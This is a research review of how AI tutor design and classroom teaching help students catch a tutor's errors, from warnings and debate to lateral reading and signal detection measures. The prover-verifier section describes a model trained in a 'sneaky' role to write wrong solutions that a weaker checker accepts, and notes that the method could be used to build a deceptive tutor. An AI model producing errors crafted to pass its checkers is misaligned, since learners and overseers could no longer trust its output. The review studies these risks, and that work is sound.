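Many students who could check a tutor's claims don't do so, and some researchers have tried to get them to check by redesigning the tutor. It can warn students about mistakes, show its sources, make them answer first or give them an opposing argument. Most of these designs have helped in at least one experiment, but none has made people reliable at catching errors. Much of the evidence comes from adults judging facts outside any course.

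### Warning that the tutor may be wrong

A warning that the tutor can make mistakes is easy to add and might remind students to check its claims. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, tested one with 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo. The pupils practised linear equations with a tutor that gave hints through a cartoon fox called Maddox. Some saw a message saying that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The others saw a message asking them only to read Maddox's messages carefully. The tutor was rule-based and made no errors.

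Pupils who saw the warning asked for more hints, 1.09 per step compared with 0.75 for those who did not. But a hint from the same tutor is not an independent check. The warning may have made pupils less sure of themselves without leading them to check anything, and Nagashima and colleagues acknowledge that asking for more help doesn't necessarily mean thinking more carefully. The two groups did not differ significantly in error rates or time per step. Class cancellations kept many pupils from taking the final test, so there are no test scores to compare. The tutor made no mistakes, so the experiment could not show whether a warning helps pupils catch them.

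Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, used an AI that made mistakes. Participants classified fictional tissue samples as healthy or diseased by whether they contained more dark cells or more light ones. People followed fewer of the AI's bad suggestions when told it was wrong 20% of the time than when told it was right 80% of the time, though the two figures mean the same thing. A general warning also made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. Even so, in the third experiment, people with the AI's help made more errors than people who worked alone.

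Warnings suited that task well because anyone could test a suggestion by looking at the colours. A student who reads "This tutor can make mistakes" above a median of 7 can't test it unless she already knows how. Many of the German schoolchildren still thought their voice tutor was always correct, even after a video about its mistakes. A message such as "Count how many values lie below this median before you use it" would be more useful because it tells the student what to do.

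### Expressing doubt

A tutor could also say how sure it is of each answer, so that students know where to look for errors. This works only if the tutor expresses more doubt about the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose 7% of a tutor's answers are wrong and it expresses doubt about every answer. Each doubtful answer is still 7% likely to be wrong, so the student can't tell which ones to check. Now suppose it expresses doubt about 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. A doubtful answer is then 31% likely to be wrong and a confident one about 3%. A student who checked only the doubtful answers, about one in seven, would examine 60% of the errors.

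Li and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every reply. Learners adopted fewer of its incorrect replies, but the effects on learning were mixed. Constant doubt can discourage learners from using a chatbot at all, so they also miss its good explanations. Li and colleagues conclude that designers need to make the chatbot's expressions of uncertainty more credible and keep learners engaged when they stop relying on it.

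A credible signal of doubt is hard to build because models are often confident when they are wrong. One method is to ask a model the same question many times and express doubt if its answers differ. This would catch the error of a tutor that sometimes gives the median as 7 and sometimes as 4.5, but it would miss errors that a model repeats every time, like some of GPT-5.1's in Deutsch and Oca's study. A student who had learned to check only the doubtful answers would probably accept those errors.

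### Showing steps and sources

A tutor that shows its working or links to a source can make checking much easier, but a detailed reply can also persuade people who don't check it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. So steps and sources should help most when checking them takes less effort than working out the answer from scratch.

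*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 American adults each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a chatbot. The chatbot was right half the time, and the researchers varied whether its replies included an explanation, links to three sources, or both. The table gives the share of people whose final answer matched the chatbot's.

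| Reply included | When the chatbot was right | When the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow the chatbot's answers, right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones. But people still followed about two-thirds of the wrong answers that came with sources but no explanation, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. Sources also raised people's confidence when the answer was wrong, so seeing links seems to have reassured some people.

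When people opened a source beneath a wrong answer, they got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they didn't. Those who clicked may already have been more careful. In a smaller study by the same researchers, one participant asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. The participant first accepted its answer, then looked at the sources and corrected it. A source works well in such a case because the mistake concerns a single fact the reader can look up.

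Explanations can expose an error if they contain something a reader can test. One reply included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. People followed wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it did not. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so differences between the questions could account for some of this gap.

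Explanations that merely persuade can still make people more accurate if the tutor is usually right. If people followed answers at the rates in the table, but the chatbot were right 93% of the time, adding explanations would raise their accuracy from 64% to 74%. They would be more accurate because they deferred to the chatbot more often, and they would be slightly worse at rejecting its errors.

Shorter replies may make errors easier to see. Li and colleagues found that learners noticed more errors involving logical fallacies when the chatbot was less wordy. The learners did not consult other resources more, so brevity probably helps mainly with mistakes that are visible in the reply. If a tutor forgets to sort a list before finding the median, the most useful line in its reply is "The middle two numbers of 2, 9, 5, 4 are 9 and 5", because a student can see that the list is out of order.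 Adding three paragraphs on why statisticians use medians would make the answer look more authoritative and the mistake harder to find.

### Making the student answer first

A student who has already worked out 4.5 will notice if the tutor's answer is 7, so designers can encourage checking by hiding the tutor's answer until she has entered her own. Researchers call steps like this "cognitive forcing functions", and *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) reported that they can reduce overreliance on AI.

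People who answer before seeing an AI's verdict can still abandon a right answer. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, students interpreted medical images and then saw an AI's verdict. Their accuracy rose by 13.0 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 9.6 points when it was wrong. Everyone judged the images first, so the study can't show how much worse they would have done seeing the verdict straight away.

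*Access Timing as Scaffolding* (Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo, 2026) tested a related design in which students must work for a while before using AI. In the study, 105 university students read three short texts about social media and self-image and answered questions on them. One group could use a chatbot throughout, and another could never use it. For the third group, a program decided when to unlock the chatbot. The program had been rewarded in training for waiting until a student had struggled.

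The group with timed access averaged 5.11 out of 8 on a later test without AI, compared with 4.03 for the group with constant access. The timed-access group was also better at judging which of their own answers were right, which could help a student decide what to check. But the group that never had AI did just as well on both measures, scoring 5.25 on the test.

Timed access may have helped simply because students used AI less. Students with timed access sent an average of 2.5 requests, and 43% sent none, while those with constant access averaged 11.3. Rotter and colleagues assigned whole sessions, not individual students, to each condition and ran only nine sessions, so differences between sessions could have affected the results. The researchers did not test whether students could spot a chatbot's errors.

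Having the student answer first can backfire when she and the tutor make the same mistake, because their agreement will make her more confident. A better design would ask her for a reason as well as a number, or have her count the values on either side of her answer before the tutor replies.

### Training a tutor to be easy to check

Students can do little to check a solution they can't follow, even if it is correct. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large OpenAI model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model could judge. In the large model's "helpful" role, the researchers rewarded it for correct solutions that the small model judged correct. In its "sneaky" role, they rewarded it for wrong solutions that the small model judged correct. They then trained the small model on both kinds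 of solution, which made it better at detecting wrong ones, and repeated the process over several rounds. They hoped that solutions a weaker model could check would also be easier for people to check.

The researchers tested this by giving human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training the large model only to get right answers made its solutions long and strange, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. After the two-model training, people judged the helpful solutions about as well as those the model wrote before any of this training, and more of the solutions were correct.

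The main drawback was lower accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model trained with this method solved 60% of problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be right. The method could also help someone build a deceptive tutor, because people found the sneaky solutions harder to judge as training went on, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that the test behind this finding may have been flawed.

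Kim and Lee avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, a "translator", rewrites the solution so that a weaker model can check it, without changing the answer. Accuracy was 56.9% with the translator and 57.0% without it. The translator also keeps the solver's mistakes, so students benefit only if the rewritten solution makes those mistakes easier to see. Kim and Lee tested no human readers and used small, old models.

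A tutor trained this way might write: "In order: 2, 4, 5, 9. Middle pair: 4 and 5. Halfway: 4.5. Two values lie below it and two above." This format makes errors easy to spot, because a tutor that failed to sort the values would show an unsorted list or unequal counts above and below the median. But a small model is only a rough stand-in for a novice, since a pupil new to medians may need to be told why the values are put in order and the model may not.

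### Adding an AI that argues the other side

A student who hears one argument has to find its flaws herself. In AI debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers, and a person decides between them after seeing each criticise the other.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this with 68 adults, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views about COVID-19. Participants judged a factual claim about the disease, went through three rounds of argument in which they could ask questions, and then judged the claim again. With two debaters, their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser that argued for the wrong side about half the time, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. When the single adviser argued against a correct first judgement, participants abandoned that judgement about half the time, which is more evidence that answering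 first gives limited protection.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with ten less familiar topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant saw only one debate, with three short turns per side. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not improve after a conversation with a single adviser (51.3% to 48.8%). The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. After a debate, participants who were at least 75% confident in their verdict were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall.

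Debate makes most sense for claims that the tutor is unsure of or that a lot of later work depends on, rather than for every answer. The single advisers in both experiments were wrong half the time, and a good tutor is wrong much less often. In Rahman and colleagues' data, people ended up right about 84% of the time when the single adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If people responded the same way to a more reliable adviser, they would be more accurate than they were with debate as long as the adviser was right more than about 70% of the time. Each debate or consultation also took about 11 minutes.

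If a tutor says the median of four values is 7, a second AI could reply that this can't be right because three of the values lie below 7. The student can check this by counting, so she doesn't have to decide which AI sounds more expert. But the researchers made sure that one debater always had the correct claim to defend. In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance which answer is correct, and two copies of the same model may both answer 7. A designer could tell the second AI to look for a test that the first AI's answer fails, whatever that answer is.

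Combining several readers' judgements may also help. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of people who had read the same debate, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Discussing the debate afterwards did not make people more accurate (63.0% before and 62.2% after). A teacher who shows a class two opposing explanations may therefore want to collect everyone's verdict before discussion begins.

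### Whether a tutor can be too easy to use

Most of these designs slow students down, and some philosophers think this is good. *Why the User-Friendliness of AI Undermines Education* (2026), a commentary in *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that learning requires "resistance", a concept from the educational theorist Philippe Meirieu, and that unrestricted chatbots remove it by making everything easy. It also considers restricted tools that put some useful difficulty back, but concludes that the evidence does not yet justify using them in education.

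The argument is persuasive about answers on demand, which lowered the Turkish students' later test scores. Rotter and colleagues found that timed access to AI was no better than none, which also fits the commentary's caution about restricted tools. But Asher and colleagues' hint-only tutor had a modest advantage over written explanations.

The argument is weaker if it covers every kind of ease. Getting the median from a tutor should perhaps take some effort, but testing it should take as little as possible. A tutor could make a student drag the four numbers into order before it shows an answer, then let her see with one tap how many lie on each side of that answer. Having to search through menus for the count or a source would only discourage her from checking. Requiring too much effort can also drive students away, as Khanmigo's questions did in Tennessee.

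### What official standards ask for

Official guidance in England now favours some of this resistance. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), updated in January, lists the features AI products need to count as safe for schools and colleges. By default, products should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. They should start with hints or partial steps, ask the learner to try a first step or explain what she understands, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. Switching to a mode that gives answers more freely should take some extra effort or need a teacher's approval.

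Under the standards, a product should also not flatter or mislead users or show "absolute, or unjustified confidence", which rules out a tutor that sounds equally sure of everything. It should mostly avoid names and characters that suggest a person, so a tutor presented as a fox called Maddox might need redesigning. Suppliers should back their claims with evidence. They should also test new versions for safety before release, which should make it harder for an update to make a tutor worse without anyone noticing.

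Products should also report to teachers how often pupils let the system do their thinking, for example by clicking a button that reveals a full solution. This could help a teacher notice a pupil who never tries anything herself. But a pupil may also click the button to compare the solution with her own, which is a good habit, and a report that doesn't distinguish the two uses could make her look lazy.

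It isn't yet clear how suppliers will interpret some of the rules, such as what counts as a genuine attempt. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites visual examples of the standards in practice for an online resource the university is developing with the department.

The standards on pupils' cognitive development cover whether the pupil or the product does the work, but they don't require a product to help pupils check its claims. A tutor could follow the rules about hints and attempts and still show a pupil a full solution that repeats her own mistake. Another rule could require a tutor to accompany each full solution with a test that a wrong answer would fail.

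## Can checking be taught?

A better tutor design helps a student only while she uses that tutor. If she learned to check claims herself, she could do so with any tutor and anything else she reads. Several teaching methods improve students' checking soon after the lessons. There is much less evidence that the improvement lasts or carries over to new subjects, and little of it involves AI tutors.

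### Lateral reading

The best-known method, lateral reading, comes from research by Sam Wineburg, Sarah McGrew and colleagues on how people judge websites. Wineburg and Ziv (2025) recall in *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words* that professional fact-checkers who met an unfamiliar site read laterally, almost immediately opening new tabs to read about it in other sources. Students more often read "vertically", staying on the page and judging it by its design, web address or level of detail.

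*Online Supplemental Materials for Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, by Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, includes a lesson on how appearances can make a source seem less or more trustworthy than it is. The Against Malaria Foundation's website has a .com address, a plain design and prominent requests for money, so students may distrust it, but other sites show that it is a respected charity. The class then looks at a tweet by a doctor with more than 280,000 followers. A search shows that he sells supplements and that the US Food and Drug Administration has warned him three times about illegal claims for his products.

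*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) reports the main trial, which compared 271 high-school students who had six one-hour lessons over three months with 228 in regular classes. The students who had the lessons improved significantly more at judging online content. Wineburg writes in Digital Inquiry Group's *College students are bombarded by misinformation* that their ability to find good information nearly doubled compared with the control group.

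The tests before and after the lessons asked the same questions about different material. In one task, each version used a climate website funded by fossil fuel companies. The results therefore show that students could apply the method to new pages of a familiar kind, but give little evidence about whether they would check a physics explanation.

Shorter courses have also produced large gains. *Lateral reading* (2021) reports that 3 of 87 students in an online nutrition course read laterally before the lessons and 67 did afterwards. At Georgia State University, 3,488 students took 150 minutes of lessons as part of a course on American government, and their scores rose by 18%. Both studies compared students with their own earlier performance, so practice with the test or the rest of the course could explain some of the gains.

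### Whether the skill lasts

CTRL-F's *The Evidence* reports that students read laterally 59% of the time after a Canadian programme, up from 11% before it, and that the skills "stick", based on another test six weeks later. *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) covers 2,278 pupils who took the programme, 994 of whom completed a delayed test. Only 316 of the pupils were in classes with a matched control group, so most of the evidence again comes from before-and-after comparisons.

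A Swedish study of 459 students at one school had a more discouraging result. In *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* (Nygren and Efimova, 2025), some classes spent about half an hour on a fact-checking workshop, while others played a game about how people spread misinformation. Three months later, neither group had improved significantly more than the control group at judging social media posts. Among the workshop students, 12% used a search engine or similar aid during the test before the workshop, and 13% did so afterwards.

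Students didn't have to look anything up during that test, so some may have known how to check claims but not been in the habit of doing it. The study could also have missed a modest benefit. Nygren and Efimova had planned for 1,000 students, and even with that many they could have reliably detected only effects of about a third of a standard deviation or more.

The amount of teaching may explain some of the difference between the Swedish and Canadian results, but the effects of training against misinformation often fade quickly. *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* cites one programme whose effect fell from 0.95 standard deviations to 0.28 within a week. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* reports that later sessions to refresh people's memory can prolong such effects. A school that wants students to keep checking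 should probably return to the subject several times a year.

### When the source is a chatbot

A lateral reader asks who is behind a claim, what evidence supports it and what independent sources say. Asking who is behind a claim is much less useful with a chatbot, because the same company is behind all its replies, true and false. Asking about evidence helps if the chatbot shows its evidence. Checking independent sources works as well as before, since a student can look up the claim instead of its author. For example, if a tutor gives the median of 2, 9, 5 and 4 as 7, the student can search for how to find a median.

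People don't necessarily make this adjustment on their own. Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026), in *When the source is a bot*, watched 30 adults investigate science-related dilemmas in 2023 with Google and with Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that cited sources. With the chatbot, participants often checked whether it had summarised its sources accurately, rather than whether the sources agreed with each other. This can catch a misquotation, but not an error in the source itself. Participants also relied on recognising the sources' names. All of them conversed with the chatbot but didn't use the conversation to test its credibility.

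Wineburg and Ziv's research group is trying out lessons that teach students to ask a chatbot for its sources and direct it towards expert ones. In a pilot study, the group showed students a ChatGPT answer with no sources, and some students praised its detail. One said it "touches on everything you could think of to ask". Asking for sources would be an improvement, but students also have to open them, and most people in the earlier experiment on chatbot links never did.

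Students also need to trace where each source got the claim, since sources that agree may not be independent. Ulysseus' *When Three Sources Are Not Enough* describes a student who confirms a claim in three sources that all ultimately rely on one industry-funded study.

### Learning from wrong solutions

Lateral reading doesn't help a student find a mistake in a calculation. To teach that skill, mathematics teachers can use incorrect worked examples, which are step-by-step solutions that contain an error. The teacher usually tells the student that the solution is wrong, asks her to find and explain the error, and then gives her a similar problem. For example, the solution might average 9 and 5 to get a median of 7, and she would have to explain why those aren't the middle two values.

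In *Using Example Problems to Improve Student Learning in Algebra*, Booth and colleagues (2013) tested this method with students using a rule-based algebra tutor. Students who explained worked examples as well as practising understood the concepts better than those who only practised, and incorrect examples seemed especially helpful. In *Delayed Learning Effects with Erroneous Examples*, McLaren, Adams and Mayer (2015) had 390 middle-school pupils either correct faulty solutions to decimal problems or solve the same problems themselves. The two groups did equally well on an immediate test, but the pupils who had corrected errors scored about a third of a standard deviation higher a week later. They enjoyed the work less, so a teacher who relied on pupils' ratings might have dropped the more effective method.

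These experiments measured how well pupils learned mathematics, not whether they would catch a tutor's mistakes. Teachers could also give pupils a mix of right and wrong solutions, without labels, so that they practise noticing errors.

The method suits mathematics and programming because a student can often find the mistake by reasoning or by running the code. Many mistakes also come from a faulty rule, such as taking the middle of an unsorted list, so understanding one helps with the next. But a history student who reads that the Peace of Westphalia dates from 1658 can't work out from the sentence that the right year is 1648, and learning it won't help her judge other dates. She would gain more from practice at looking dates up.

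Good examples of incorrect solutions take time to collect. *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) proposes a way to generate solutions that each show a chosen type of student error. These solutions could make lessons easier to prepare, but students who will check an AI tutor should also practise on the tutor's own errors, which may differ from those students make.

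### Finding errors in AI output

Some courses already ask students to find mistakes in a chatbot's work. Dang and Nguyen's *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations* describes a compulsory econometrics course at a UK business school in which 211 second-year students had to identify false statements in ChatGPT-3.5's answers as part of their coursework. The paper reports the results inconsistently, stating in one place that 20% failed to detect the errors and in another that only 20% succeeded.

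Two months later, Dang and Nguyen ran an experiment to test whether learning about their classmates' results changed students' attitudes. They randomly chose some students to read that few of their classmates had found the errors, then asked everyone how worried they were about AI errors and how confident they felt about detecting them. Only 43 students replied. According to the paper's text, those who read the statement were less confident and more worried, but the table of results shows the opposite. We therefore can't tell from the study how the information affected students' trust in AI. We also can't tell whether looking for errors made them better at checking, because all the students had done the same coursework.

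Students may need help to look beyond the most obvious faults. In *Evaluating AI-generated curriculum designs in vocational education*, many students said people must check AI-made teaching plans. When they judged such plans themselves, they spotted visible problems fairly consistently, such as too little time or a task that was too hard, but they less often considered whether the plan's activities and assessments matched its aims.

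*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* reports a similar reliance on what stands out. Nearly half of students' comments about how they recognise AI errors mentioned answers that seemed illogical, inconsistent or unexpected, and nearly a fifth mentioned answers that were too long, too general or irrelevant. These signs would not help students catch a short, sensible-looking solution that leaves a list unsorted. Exercises should therefore include plausible errors and ask students to explain what is wrong, so that a lucky guess earns little credit.

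### A general skill or knowledge of the subject

Researchers disagree about whether students can learn a general skill of checking claims or mainly need to know each subject well. The philosopher John McPeck argued in *Critical Thinking and Education* (1981) that thinking is always about something in particular, so it makes little sense to teach critical thinking apart from a subject. Nygren and Efimova cite Swedish research in which subject knowledge appeared to matter most for students' scores on national test questions about critical thinking. They also cite evidence that people who read laterally about unfamiliar topics can rely on poor sources and end up misinformed.

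Expertise in one field doesn't seem to protect people from being misled in another. According to a 2023 Education Week article, even award-winning academics are taken in when they judge websites outside their field. Fact-checkers routinely deal with topics they haven't studied, and the lateral reading trials suggest that students can learn some of the fact-checkers' methods in a few hours.

Nygren and Efimova's study also tested lessons about misinformation within particular subjects, and these had no significant lasting effect either. In history, for example, students investigated an online debate about whether the botanist Linnaeus was a racist. But a few lessons add little to what students know about a subject, so the result is only weak evidence against the view that subject knowledge is what matters.

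The two sides are partly describing different kinds of checks. A student can ask whether an author has a conflict of interest, or whether experts agree, without understanding much of the science, but she needs to know some mathematics to tell whether a proof is valid. AI tutors often give her an explanation with no author to investigate, so she depends more on her own knowledge of the subject than she would with a website.

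Some parts of checking could still carry over between subjects, such as pausing before accepting an answer and looking for something that would have to be true if the answer were right. But a student who has learned to do this with medians needs to know what to look for in chemistry. Schools could encourage the general habit in every class while each teacher shows students quick tests for that subject, such as checking the units in a physics answer.

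### The risk of general suspicion

Lessons about errors could make students distrust everything. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong (*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*). These interventions reduced false beliefs but also made people more sceptical of accurate information.

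People can come to distrust AI more without getting better at judging its claims. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports experiments in which warning people in advance lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article. Correcting the article's specific claims worked better, and combining the correction with the warning eliminated the article's influence. A teacher who explains why a particular answer is wrong may therefore do more good than one who only tells the class that chatbots make mistakes.

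Education can help people identify false reports without undermining their trust in reliable sources, as it did in two studies reported in Swedish Defence University's *We can get better at detecting disinformation without losing trust* (2025). In Nygren and Efimova's study, students who took the workshop rated one true post as more reliable three months afterwards than they had before it (2.94 versus 2.43 on a seven-point scale). The control group's rating barely changed, but the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

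Whether students learn to check may depend on the exercises. If every AI answer in a lesson contains a mistake, a student can succeed by rejecting them all. Including correct answers, and deducting marks when she rejects them, would reward her for telling right answers from wrong ones.

### What PISA 2029 will test

PISA, the OECD's international assessment of 15-year-olds, will include media and AI literacy in 2029, which will provide data on some of these skills. ACER, the Australian organisation that will run the assessment, expects more than 90 countries and economies to take part. According to Media & Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students’ Media and AI Literacy*, students will work in simulated online environments that include social media and generative AI tools.

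*Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of the framework, which the OECD may still revise. The draft treats AI output as a kind of media message whose credibility, quality and purpose students should judge. Students should also understand that training data and design choices can build values and biases into that output. "Analyse and evaluate" is one of the draft's five areas of competence, which also include creating content and acting ethically.

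In the draft's example task, a student analyses news on a website. She can read laterally by opening a new tab, searching with her own keywords and comparing several pages. The draft describes media and AI literacy as something schools can teach across subjects, which is closer to the view that checking is a general skill. A student could do well on such a task and still accept a wrong median from her tutor, because finding that mistake takes mathematics.

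## How can we measure whether a course builds or erodes checking?

To measure whether a course changes how well students check claims, evaluators have to show them a mix of true and false claims before and after the course and record which ones they reject. Few courses do this. Most rely on test scores, satisfaction surveys or trust ratings, all of which can improve while checking gets worse.

### Measures that can mislead

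When students can use an AI tutor during a test, their scores partly reflect the tutor's ability. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses records from ALEKS, a mathematics platform, to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which they can't. After ChatGPT's release, the odds of a right answer on word problems, relative to graph problems, rose by 85% in unsupervised college placement tests and fell by 25% in supervised ones. For a question that 60% of students would otherwise get right, these changes would mean about 74% getting it right unsupervised and 53% supervised. The 25% figure is uncertain (the plausible range is 2% to 44%), and nobody observed which students used AI. But a change in the curriculum or the student body would be unlikely to push the two sets of scores in opposite directions.

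Satisfaction is no better. In the decimals experiment by McLaren and colleagues, pupils learned more from correcting faulty solutions but enjoyed the work less.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue from a review of 22 experiments that people's stated trust in AI doesn't show whether they rely on it appropriately. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who said they had little trust in AI but used it heavily, partly because they feared looking foolish in front of a teaching assistant. One called it "terrible at math" but added, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". A course might lower such a student's trust without changing how she uses the tutor.

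A benchmark can grade a tutor without involving any learners. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) sorts 48 ways a tutor can harm learning into 11 categories, one of which includes getting students to accept claims because the tutor sounds confident. Suppose a student working on 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2. A safe tutor invites her to substitute 2 and see, while an unsafe one tells her that x = 5 and gives the whole derivation.

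The benchmark contains 3,135 single exchanges and 2,820 longer conversations in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The student's lines are scripted to elicit bad teaching from the tutor, and three language models vote on whether each reply is harmful. In the category covering over-trust and dependence, the average rate of harmful replies was 17.7% in single exchanges and 77.8% in longer conversations. The eleven models tested are now old, and the scripts make harmful replies more likely than they would be in ordinary use.

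A school could use such results to avoid a tutor that hands over answers too easily. But even the benchmark's scores for whether "students" learned more are assigned by a model that reads scripted conversations. A tutor could get full marks for inviting students to substitute 2 into the equation, even if no real student did.

### Separating skill from suspicion

A good test of checking has to measure how well a student tells true claims from false ones separately from how readily she calls claims false. Signal detection theory does this with two rates. The hit rate is the share of false claims that she flags as false, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true claims that she flags as false.

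Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain the idea behind the theory. Each claim seems more or less suspicious to the student, and she flags those that seem suspicious enough. False claims seem more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap. Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. Her criterion, c, shows where she sets the bar for flagging a claim:

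d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A student who can't tell true claims from false ones has a d′ of 0, and a higher d′ means better discrimination. A negative c means that she leans towards flagging claims, and a positive c that she leans towards accepting them.

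Suppose two students each judge 40 claims, 8 of which are false.

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| True claims flagged | 4 of 32 | 24 of 32 |
| Hit rate | 75% | 87.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 12.5% | 75% |
| d′ | 0.67 + 1.15 ≈ 1.8 | 1.15 − 0.67 ≈ 0.5 |
| c | 0.24 | −0.91 |

Student B catches more errors than Student A, but only because she flags 31 of the 40 claims. She is much worse than A at telling true claims from false ones. A teacher who counted only the errors caught would rank B first. Ranking by the percentage of correct judgements puts A first, at 85% to 37.5%, but that measure is also flawed because a student who flagged nothing would score 80%.

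A course that turned students like A into students like B would appear to have taught them to catch errors. Early studies of Bad News, an online game that teaches players the tricks behind misinformation, gave a similar impression because players rated false headlines as less reliable afterwards. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a re-analysis which found that, in all but two cases, the game had made players more sceptical of headlines in general without improving their ability to tell true from false.

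Seabrooke and colleagues then looked again at one of the exceptions, a study in India. Every participant had judged one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. When the researchers swapped the sets for about half of 150 new participants, they found no significant improvement.

Training can also improve people's judgment rather than just make them more suspicious. *Generative AI Literacy Training* (2026) reports on intelligence analysts who learned to spot AI-generated images. Their ability to tell the images apart (d′) rose by 0.36, while their threshold for calling an image fake (c) moved by only −0.12, which could easily be chance.

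Calculating d′ assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for true and false claims, and we can't test this assumption with yes-or-no answers. The calculation also fails if a student flags all 8 false claims, because z(100%) is infinite. Researchers often avoid this by counting 8 out of 8 as 7.5 out of 8.

Checking is easier to measure if students rate each claim from "certainly true" to "certainly false". Researchers can then estimate how often a false claim gets a more suspicious rating than a true one, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings, and the figure was 77%. They flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. Yet they revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of the others.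 A test for students should therefore record both what they flag and their final answers.

### What happens when errors are rare

On the test, 6 of student A's 10 flags are correct. If she then uses a tutor that is wrong only 2% of the time, 20 of every 1,000 claims are false, and she flags 15 of them. She also flags 12.5% of the 980 true claims, or about 122. Only about 11% of her flags are now correct, although her skill hasn't changed. About 2% of student B's flags would be correct with the same tutor.

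AI systems that look for rare mistakes have the same problem. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) tested models on finding students who reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. At the natural rate of such cases, 1.6%, the best model would raise about 4.3 false alarms for each case it found.

The figures for student A assume that she flags claims as readily as she did on the test, but people often flag less readily when errors are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the cases the radiologists saw were cancers, and they missed 30% of the inserted ones. When six of them later read all 100 images in a single session, where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. They also raised more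 false alarms in that session (27% compared with 20%), though the difference was not statistically significant.

By these figures, c was −0.28 in the session and 0.16 in ordinary work, so the radiologists were less ready to report a cancer when cancers were rare. Their d′ was also lower in ordinary work, at about 1.4 instead of 1.8. The settings differed in other ways too, since the radiologists knew the session was an experiment. But laboratory studies have found the same pattern many times, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as stubborn.

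Feedback may make people more likely to miss rare errors. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which people became less inclined to report rare road hazards only when they were told after each trial whether they had been right. People probably learn from the feedback how rare the hazards are. A test in which 20% of claims are false can measure students' skill at checking, but it probably overstates how many errors they would catch in a tutor that is nearly always right.

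### Reliance, confidence and records of checking

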